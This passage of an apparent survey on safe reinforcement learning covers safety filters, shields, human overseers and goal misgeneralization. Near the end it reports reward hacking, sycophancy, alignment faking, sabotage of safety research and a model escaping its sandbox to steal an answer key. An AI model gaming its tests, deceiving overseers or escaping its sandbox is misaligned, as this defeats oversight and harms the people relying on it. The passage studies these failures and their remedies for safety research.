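The difference d − J_C(π) is the safety margin, and η sets the strength of the barrier. The barrier's push away from the limit is proportional to η divided by the margin, so it is 100 times stronger at a margin of 0.1 than at a margin of 10. The logarithm is undefined once the policy crosses the limit, so the agent must start with a policy within the limit and take steps small enough to stay there.

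Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this idea to training from human judgements. Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, learns how to improve a policy by making small random changes to it and asking people to compare the results. These people could therefore see unsafe output from an altered policy even when the main policy is safe. Chen and colleagues require every policy the agent runs, including the altered ones, to meet the harmlessness limits.

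Before each update, people judge whether a sample of responses is harmless. The algorithm estimates the margin from their answers and uses the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. It then chooses a step that can't use up more than half of any margin. The guarantee holds with high probability for all policies in training, including the final one. It assumes that the starting policy has some margin, that the designer knows how quickly a policy's value can change with its weights, and that people's answers depend on the true harmlessness in a known way.

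On a small artificial task with six states, 66.6 per cent of a Lagrangian method's policies broke at least one limit when judgements were plentiful, and 68.9 per cent did when they were scarce. None of ZO-LBPG's policies broke a limit in either case. In a test with the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 43.5 per cent of the Lagrangian method's policies were over the limit, compared with none of ZO-LBPG's. But ZO-LBPG's final model was less helpful. Its helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, while the Lagrangian method's rose to 2.94.

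The language-model test was much smaller than ordinary training, since Chen and colleagues adjusted only eight parameters and froze the rest of the model. At their settings, a full run of 300 updates takes about 157 million judgements, all from simulated evaluators. The harmlessness limit also applies to a policy's average, so a policy can meet it while some of its responses are harmful, as Peng and colleagues showed for *Safe RLHF*.

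### Trying policies in a learned model first

An agent can also learn a model that predicts the results of its actions, and practice in that model before acting. Simulated mistakes cause no real harm, but the model may be wrong where the agent has little experience. Most methods therefore assume the worst where the model is uncertain.

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost. In tasks small enough to fit in a table, the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state. With high probability, every policy whose predicted cost stays within the limit after the penalty is added is also safe in reality, so the guarantee covers the whole of training. But the penalty can be so large that no policy meets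 the limit. For practical use, including tasks with robots and camera images, Ma and colleagues scaled the penalty by a factor that rises after the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is below it. The Lagrangian multiplier is adjusted by the same kind of rule, and both react only after a violation.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) starts from a set of policies known to be safe. The agent runs the policy in this set whose results it is least sure about and uses the data to improve its model. It can then show that similar policies are also safe and add them to the set. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches from gathering information to maximizing reward within the enlarged set. As and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe in every training episode and ends with a nearly optimal policy, provided that the dynamics are smooth and the model's margins of error are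 reliable. Their version for camera images replaces the statistical model in the proof with neural networks. It had far fewer violations than other methods, but it still had some.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* needs only one safe policy to start with. At each step, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes the proposed action and then hands over to the safe policy. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action; otherwise, the safe policy takes over. For example, with a limit of 25 and a cost so far of 12, the agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 9, but not one with an estimate of 14. In the learned model, an episode ends whenever the safe policy would have to take over, so the agent learns to avoid these situations when it can get more reward by doing so.

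With high probability, this rule keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode of training, if the safe policy really is safe and the model's margins of error are right. The proof covers the learned policy together with its fallback. The guarantee would not hold if a designer released the learned policy alone, because during training the agent could propose unsafe actions and the safe policy would take over.

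### Toy tasks and real hazards

Critics can object that low costs in such tasks are weak evidence of safety in the real world. A hazard in Safety Gym is a circle that the robot can drive through, and each mistake adds 1 to the cost without stopping the robot. Ray and colleagues describe the environments as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not exact simulations of them. Failures are therefore more informative than successes. An algorithm that can't keep to a limit after 10 million harmless practice steps is unlikely to do so on a real machine, but one that succeeds may have relied on conditions that don't hold there.

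The best reply comes from experiments on hardware. The race car in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* stayed within its limit while learning on a real track, with a model that had real errors. This is good evidence for methods that begin with a safe policy and keep it as a fallback, but not for Lagrangian methods, which had trouble even in the simulated building.

It also does not answer the objection for the worst hazards. The limit in Safety Gym allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, which may be acceptable if each one scuffs a shelf but not if it is a collision with a person.

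## Blocking unsafe actions before they are taken

A limit on average cost still allows some accidents. Where one accident would be too many, the designer can add a safety filter, which checks each action before the agent carries it out. At every step, the policy proposes an action a in the current state s. The filter checks a against a model of danger, and the agent then executes

F(s, a) = a, if a passes the check

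F(s, a) = a safe replacement, if it does not

A filter checks actions the same way however good the policy is, so it can protect both an untrained policy that acts at random and a fully trained one. Its model of danger supplies the prior knowledge that trial and error can't. But if the designer removes the filter after training, safety in deployment depends on what the policy learned while the filter was correcting its actions.

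### Shields, projections and backup policies

A filter has to check more than the next step. Suppose the warehouse robot is driving towards a wall at two cells per step, with two free cells ahead. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one cell per step, and then it moves. If it keeps its speed, it crosses both free cells without touching anything. On the next step it can slow only to one cell per step, so it hits the wall. The filter therefore has to make the robot brake on the first step.

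*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute such a filter, called a shield, automatically. The designer supplies a simplified model of the environment and states the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events, such as "the robot never touches a wall". For a rule like this, an algorithm can mark every state that breaks it, then repeatedly mark any state in which all actions may lead to a marked state, until no more can be marked. The shield blocks any action that may lead to a marked state. In all the test scenarios, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases they learned better.

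Such a shield can be too strict on a slippery floor, where almost any move near a hazard could cause an accident. Probabilistic shields instead calculate the risk of each action and block those whose risk exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world where the agent can slip into lava. With either threshold, the agent earned a high reward early in training and had only a few accidents. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

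When actions are continuous, such as a speed or a steering angle, the filter can choose the safe action closest to the proposed one. This is called projection. For a proposed action u, the filter solves

minimise ½ ‖u′ − u‖² over all actions u′

subject to g(s, u′) ≤ 0

where g is at most zero for safe actions. One way to define safe actions uses a control barrier function h(s), which is positive inside the safe region and falls to zero at its edge. As Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, explain, the filter can require that

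h(next state) ≥ ρ × h(current state)

with ρ between 0 and 1. Let h be the robot's distance from a wall, let ρ be 0.8, and let the robot make ten decisions a second. At a distance of 1 metre, it may use up 0.2 metres in the next tenth of a second, so its speed must be at most 2 metres per second. The filter leaves a proposal of 1.5 unchanged and turns a proposal of 5 into 2. At 0.8 metres the limit drops to 1.6, and it keeps shrinking, so the robot never reaches the wall. The calculation assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A heavy robot would need a different h that allows for its braking distance.

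A filter can also hand control to a backup policy, which for the race car in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* was full braking. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares shields with an older engineering design, the simplex architecture, in which a fail-safe mechanism guards a system with a learned controller.

### A person who blocks actions

Some dangers are too varied to write down as a formula, so *Trial without Error* used people to check the agents' actions. Two of the researchers watched deep reinforcement learning agents play Atari games, slowed down enough for them to react in time. Whenever an agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The human oversight lasted about 4.5 hours per game. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the overseer's decisions and took over for the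 remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

The researchers defined a catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A player can avoid all of these at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the games, and the catastrophes are easier to block than an error whose effects appear hundreds of frames later.

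Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes each in Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. With oversight, agents had none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000.

In Road Runner, agents can discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level and score more points. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, in which it moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there to be caught. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The Blocker failed to stop the agent, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained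 the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

They also estimated how much human work the method needs:

Human time = time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × attempts needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The total was small because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, it made about one attempt per 100,000 frames. If it had attempted them this rarely from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them all.

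The researchers suggested calling the overseer only when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. That would save time, but the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of danger.

### What the agent learns from a blocked action

When a filter replaces an unsafe action, the agent learns from the consequences of the replacement instead of the action it proposed. For example, if the reward for the robot one metre from the wall equals its speed, proposals of 2, 5 and 10 metres per second all become 2 and earn a reward of 2. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the safe proposal. If the designer removes the filter, a policy that has settled on 10 metres per second will drive into the wall.

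Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing and show that it can also slow learning. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the return of each action, and shift the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. A perfect critic gives the same estimate for every proposal above 2 metres per second, so it provides no direction for the shift. In one of their examples, a quadrotor's policy kept proposing unsafe actions, and even after projection these didn't reach the best safe action.

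A designer can try to avoid the problem by making the filter part of the policy instead of the environment. The critic then rates only the executed action, and the algorithm calculates how that action changes with the proposal. But if the proposal drops from 5 to 4.9, the executed action stays at 2, so the calculated change is zero and the policy again gets no signal about which way to change. Markgraf and colleagues proved that both designs have the same optimal value. For one family of algorithms with random policies, even each update is identical.

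The two designs perform differently with algorithms that learn a deterministic policy. In tests with one such algorithm, TD3, some runs failed to converge on a quadrotor task and a navigation task when the filter was part of the policy. Training was more reliable with the filter in the environment. Markgraf and colleagues explain that a learned critic is never perfectly flat, so its errors can leave a gradient for the policy to follow, whereas the projection can make the gradient exactly zero.

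The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 0.5, proposing 5 now gives a reward of 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, while proposing 2 still gives 2. The agent can therefore learn to avoid an unsafe action that it has never carried out. In the experiments, however, large values of w sometimes hurt performance badly on a pendulum task. On the navigation task, all of the remedies slightly lowered the return of A2C, an algorithm with a stochastic policy.

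### Training an agent to manage without its filter

Engineers may want to remove a filter after training because it needs more computing power than a robot carries or more accurate measurements than its sensors provide. Two methods from 2021 penalize the policy when the filter intervenes, to make removal safe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, which starts with a backup policy. For each proposed action, SAILR estimates the probability of eventual failure if the agent takes that action and then hands over to the backup. It intervenes if this estimate exceeds the one for following the backup immediately by more than a threshold η. This comparison matters when even the backup is risky. For example, if braking on ice has a 5 per cent chance of failure, SAILR blocks only actions that are riskier than braking by more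 than η, whereas a rule that blocked every action with a risk above 1 per cent would block everything.

The backup policy then guides the agent to safety, but the learning algorithm treats the intervention as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from these altered records. For the final policy without its filter, Wagener and colleagues proved that

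P(failure) ≤ P(backup fails) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + ε

The probabilities give less weight to later failures, according to the discount factor γ. The first term on the right is the filter's estimate, σ allows for errors that make the filter underestimate danger, and ε is how far the final policy falls short of the best possible return in the altered task. During training, with the filter on, the same bound applies without ε. Removing the filter therefore adds at most ε to the risk.

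The bound can still be too loose to be useful. Rewards in the proof lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the highest possible return is 100. If a policy falls just 1 point short of the best return, ε = 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The filter can also reduce performance by keeping the agent away from places where the best policy would go. With the same γ, if the filter would override the best policy with a probability of 1 per cent, the final policy may lose up to 2 + ε points of return.

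In one experiment, safe training led to an unsafe final policy. A simulated two-legged robot, the half-cheetah, had to run fast while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. With a simple filter that predicted the height after the proposed action, the robot broke no constraints in training, but its final policy was consistently unsafe without the filter. A filter that planned several steps ahead led to final policies that were safe on their own. Training with either filter led to far fewer violations than training with methods based on cost limits.

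Wagener and colleagues think the simple filter probably failed because in some states it blocked every action. For example, once the robot at the wall is moving at speed two with no free cells left, every action leads to a crash, so a filter that looks only one step ahead has to block them all. The agent can't avoid the penalty there, and the reward collected on the way may outweigh it. The intervention saves the robot each time during training, but the same policy crashes without the filter.

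The other method, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021), corrects the probabilities with which the policy chooses its actions. A "safety guide" plans a fixed number of steps ahead and searches for the distribution of actions closest to the policy's own that keeps the chance of leaving the safe region below a tolerance at each step. Training penalises the agent for the distance between the two distributions. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that the policy with the highest penalised return needs no corrections in the states it visits, so the designer can remove the guide. If training ends before reaching this policy, the remaining penalty indicates where the policy still relies on the guide.

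They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover near the ground without hitting it or tilting too far. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, their bound would have permitted 10,000 unsafe steps in a million. They also shrank the safe region slightly to leave a buffer, and the quadrotor then completed a million training steps without a violation. After they removed the guide, the policy still flew full episodes of 250 steps. These results come from the best five of ten runs, and the guide used the same linear equations as the simulator. The results show that the method can work when the designer knows how the machine moves, but not how well it works when the model is inaccurate.

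Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both a filter and a reward for proposing safe actions. The real robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter. In their navigation tests, a policy trained with only the filter performed much worse when they removed it, while a policy trained with both the filter and the reward continued to work.

The Pong agent in *Trial without Error* also received penalties for blocked actions. With its weights frozen, it still attempted a catastrophe about once in 330 episodes when it sampled actions from its policy, but never when it always took the most probable action. Before removing a filter, a designer can likewise count how often the frozen policy triggers it.

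### Keeping the filter in use

The alternative is to keep the filter permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this need not limit how well the agent can perform, although many researchers have assumed that it does. The theorem applies to a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged. An action is safe if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it.

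A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and allows every safe one, so the best policy with the filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The filtered environment is also an ordinary decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such processes converges here too. The proof assumes that every episode starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It covers the policy and the filter together, so the policy by itself may still propose unsafe actions all the time.

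Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task the car drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circled at high speed inside a square wall. Both filters used the same learned fallback policy. The value-based filter used a neural network to predict whether the proposed action was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely.

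The rollout-based filter had no violations in five training runs on either task. The value-based filter had some because of errors in its network, though fewer than CPO or an algorithm that ended the episode after a violation. With either filter, the final policy earned at least as much reward as those of the two unfiltered methods. On the circling task, the car with the rollout-based filter also learned faster, probably because it spent less time driving dangerously. The violation counts cover only the training of the driving policy. The fallback policy and its network had already been trained in a simulator, and the rollout-based filter needed a simulator at every step to check its predictions.

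Two more papers keep the filter in use. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter searches for the closest action that a learned critic rates as safe and uses a fallback policy if it finds none. The paper calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the agent then learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through the filter, without adding a safety term to the reward.

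Even without a penalty, an agent can learn to avoid overrides if they reduce its reward, for instance because the fallback policy brakes hard and makes it late. If the replacement action earns as much reward as any safe action, as in the wall example, the agent has no such incentive. This does no harm while the filter works, but if a broken sensor or a software update disabled the filter, the policy's unsafe actions would be carried out. A penalty for interventions is therefore a useful backup even if the designer intends to keep the filter.

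### When the model of danger is wrong

The main objection to filters is that they work only as well as their models of which actions are unsafe and when. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for at least an approximate model the main downside of their own method, but argue that this model can be much simpler than the task. For example, a shield against collisions needs to represent positions and speeds, but not how to plan deliveries or how the policy's network works.

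When even a simple model isn't available, the filter can learn one from data. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, do this with a critic that estimates the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. The agent has a risk budget, the expected cost it may still incur. If its proposed mix of actions would exceed the budget, the filter mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. Without discounting, the share of this backup action is

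λ = (t − x) / (t − q)

where x is the budget, t the expected cost of the proposal and q that of the backup. With a budget of 25, a proposal that costs 40 and a backup that costs 10, the agent uses the backup half the time. An ordinary shield would block a risky action completely, while ProSh permits it occasionally, as the best policy in the earlier example of the two delivery routes requires. The budget limits only the average, however, so single episodes can still exceed it.

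ProSh's guarantee during training depends on the critic's largest error, Δ. The expected cost may exceed the starting budget by up to

2Δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.05 permits an excess of 10 over the limit, which was itself 10 in four of the six tasks tested. Early in training, when the critic has little data, the error could be much larger. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the method can approach the best possible return, but only in environments without randomness.

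In practice, ProSh did better than this bound suggests. It kept its cost within the limit throughout training on two tasks with a speed limit, and after a short initial period on two circling tasks. On the two harder tasks, which had a goal and hazards, its average cost stayed near or below the limit of 5, but the variation between its three runs extended above that limit. A version of Sauté RL always stayed within the limit on these harder tasks but earned almost no reward.

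A shield can also take uncertainty into account. A risky action can look safe after a few tries without an accident, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such errors undermine a shield's guarantee. Its method learns a model that allows for this uncertainty and computes a shield that is safe with a stated confidence, both during and after learning. As the model improves, the shield can permit more actions.

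*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model, the shield and the policy together to try to keep the agent safe while it is still collecting data. The designer has to know all the states and which transitions between them are possible, but not how likely each transition is. This requirement is easier to meet for a small grid world than for a robot with a camera.

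The Road Runner agent exposed a further weakness of learned filters. If a policy earns more reward by getting past the filter, it will tend to find the filter's mistakes through trial and error. The Pong Blocker stopped even an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, but that zone was a single strip of the screen and easy to recognise. *FAITH* keeps earlier unsafe and near-unsafe steps in its data so that the filter can still detect them as the policy changes. This helps with known dangers, but not with a new one such as the corner in Road Runner. More data and wider margins also can't help with a harm that the requirement leaves out, such as a blocked fire exit.

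## Why a policy that looked safe in training can do harm in use

Many policies run without a filter after release, and one that finished training with no recorded safety violations can still do harm in use. Its environment may have changed, it may have learned a goal that matched the reward only by coincidence, or the reward itself may have been wrong. Some policies also face opponents who look for situations where the policy fails.

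### Changed surroundings

In the lava test that Leike and colleagues built, the shortest path on the training map runs right beside the lava. DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* explains that on a second map the lava has shifted by one cell and covers that path, but a slightly longer way round is still open. Agents trained on the first map with A2C and Rainbow, an extended DQN, had average returns of −78.5 and −72.5 on the second. Reaching the goal adds 50 to the return and each step subtracts 1, so an agent that walked round the lava would have scored above zero. Instead, the agents behaved erratically, with some running straight at the lava and others bumping into the same wall for the whole episode, which scores −100.

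Nothing in training had required the networks to take account of where the lava was. On a single map, a fixed series of moves earns as much reward as a rule for steering around red cells, so training doesn't favour the rule over the series. A long record without accidents on that map therefore doesn't show which of the two an agent has learned.

Leike and colleagues suggest two ways to solve the task. The agent could observe the lava and steer around it, or it could take the route that stays furthest from the lava on the training map, so that a shift of one cell does no harm. The second resembles the detour SARSA takes along the top of the cliff grid.

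Designers usually train agents on many randomly varied maps, a technique called domain randomisation, which would probably have prevented the failure. Leike and colleagues deliberately used only one training map, because randomisation would have made the second map just another familiar case. Their choice makes sense for the changes that matter most in practice, those the designer didn't think to vary. A designer can easily foresee that shelves will move, but may not foresee a new floor coating that interferes with the robot's distance sensors. Moving a policy from a simulator to a real machine raises the same difficulty.

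### A goal that matched the reward only in training

The agents in the lava test lost their skills on the new map. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that kept their skills in new surroundings but used them for the wrong purpose. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives its only reward, 10, for reaching a coin. The levels varied widely in training, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles well but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

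The reward was correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, and going right seems to have been easier to learn. When just 2 per cent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin far less often.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the network that estimates the return. Across 950 images from different parts of the levels, its estimate was highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, but the policy took the agent through the wall in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached it. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a designer who inspected only the critic would have drawn the wrong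 conclusion about the policy.

An agent that keeps its skills in a new situation can do more harm than one that loses them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random usually earns a reward of about 0 or 1, which is more than the agent earned by following the bot.

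Sometimes the agent itself creates the new situation. In another of Shah and colleagues' tests, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it. It can also collect shields, which destroy monsters on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, this agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen what happens after the monsters are gone, and it behaved correctly.

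High reward in training is weak evidence of the right goal for a simple mathematical reason, which Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels on which the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour. A policy that always follows the wrong goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so

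Average loss in training ≤ α

If such levels make up a share β of those met in use, and the policy loses more than C on each, then

Average loss in use > β × C

With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.72 in use. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return could therefore produce this policy. The result shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is likely, because it doesn't establish which nearly optimal policy a network will learn.

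Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many such levels training needs. In one of their three maze tasks, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training on random levels, the mouse learned to run to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere on about 10 per cent of levels. A task with keys and chests needed a similar share, and a third task needed about 1 per cent. The 2 per cent that greatly helped in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

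They compared ordinary training with methods in which an adversary chooses training levels with high regret, where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more of these levels until it learns to go for the cheese. In the cheese task, all versions of this method worked when only 1 per cent of the original levels separated the two goals. The strongest version worked at every share of such levels tested above zero, down to 1 in 100,000, but it calculated the best possible return exactly, which designers can rarely do. On the keys task, one version that estimated the best return from experience did worse than ordinary training.

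The method also needs a correct reward on the rare levels and a way to generate them. If the designer's level generator never moves the cheese, an adversary that can only choose among the generator's levels cannot find one where the cheese has moved. Another approach is to let the agent learn from the new surroundings. In *CoinRun* (2023), a reply to the original experiments, an agent continued to learn on levels where the coin had moved and generalised correctly, even though it received no information about rewards there. This approach requires samples of the new conditions before release.

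### A reward that was wrong from the start

An agent that has learned exactly the behaviour it was rewarded for can still do harm if the reward is wrong. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent played a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

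The points were meant to guide the player round the course. DeepMind (2020) notes that such intermediate rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each position has a value and the agent receives the change in value when it moves. Without discounting, these changes add up to zero over a full circle, so the agent gains nothing from them by circling.

A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In training, several reward signals had rated the model's responses, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.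 OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's own evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April the sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

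OpenAI's trial with users could hardly have caught the model's sycophancy, because the trial relied partly on the same ratings as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in such a trial, even with more users or a wider range of questions. OpenAI needed a separate measure of sycophancy, and it has since added one to its release process.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgements, even when the measurements look good. The original decision had some justification, since a company that withheld every update because a few testers felt uneasy would release very little.

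Measuring an agent's reward after release can help identify the cause of a failure. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets little reward, so a designer who was still measuring it would notice the problem. The boat and the sycophantic model both scored well on the measure used to train them, so the same check would not have revealed a problem.

### Opponents who look for weak spots

Most of the failures described so far happened when a policy came across an unfamiliar situation by chance, but an opponent can seek out such situations deliberately. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They froze KataGo's network and trained a second policy to beat it. This adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although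 it loses to human amateurs.

The adversary's best-known trick is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it, and KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, which probably gave it little practice with such rings. The same trick worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

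KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness. A failure rate is an average over the situations a policy encounters, and here the opponent chooses those situations. Because the final policy doesn't change, an opponent who has found one winning line can use it repeatedly.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training the program on positions from the known attack, alternating many rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of network. Some of the defended programs resisted the old attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. This is discouraging because Go is a favourable case for defenders, with fixed rules and unlimited practice games. The attackers needed a great many games against their target,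 so a developer could try to prevent such attacks by limiting access, but this wouldn't stop people from copying a published trick.

### How habits formed in training spread

A policy can also keep preferences from an earlier stage of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained for another 3 million steps with a different object as the goal. Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for checking. After the second stage, agents still favoured features of their first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. An agent's reward at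 the end of training would not reveal these preferences, because they affect its behaviour only when it has a choice of objects.

Developers train language models in several stages too, and the behaviour that worries researchers most is reward hacking, or earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated. The circling boat is a simple example. An early controlled study by Anthropic found that reward hacking can in principle develop into worse behaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the company tested this in realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

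Researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or through its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. As expected, the model learned to cheat. In one hack, its code ended the test program early with a success signal, so the grading software recorded a pass for a solution that didn't work.

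It also began to misbehave in ways that had never earned it a reward. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who evaluated it only in chat would have thought the problem was solved.

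Three measures helped. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, and safety training on more varied situations reduced it. The third was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model then cheated on nearly every task, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that a model normally associates cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission to cheat weakens the association. Because inoculation does not stop the cheating, it is best suited as a backup for hacks the developer has failed to find.

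The researchers supplied the hacks and picked tasks that allowed them, so their results don't show how often this happens in normal training. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute looked for the effect outside Anthropic's systems and found some of it, as they report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

*Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a larger experiment from 2026. Anthropic trained a model on 80 production environments that the company knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. The version before this training never made such attacks. The model behaved well when it had no obvious grader to satisfy, so ordinary tests of its conduct gave little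 sign of the problem.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If cheating is what spreads, less of it should now spread. However, a low rate of cheating in tests can't rule out rare cases with serious consequences.

### What clean trials can prove

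If a policy fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n clean trials, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 10,000 clean episodes, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with 500 million weekly users would fail about 150,000 times a week even if each person used it only once.

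One failure in the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer retrains the policy to fix the fault, the result is a new policy, so strictly speaking the count of trials restarts at zero.

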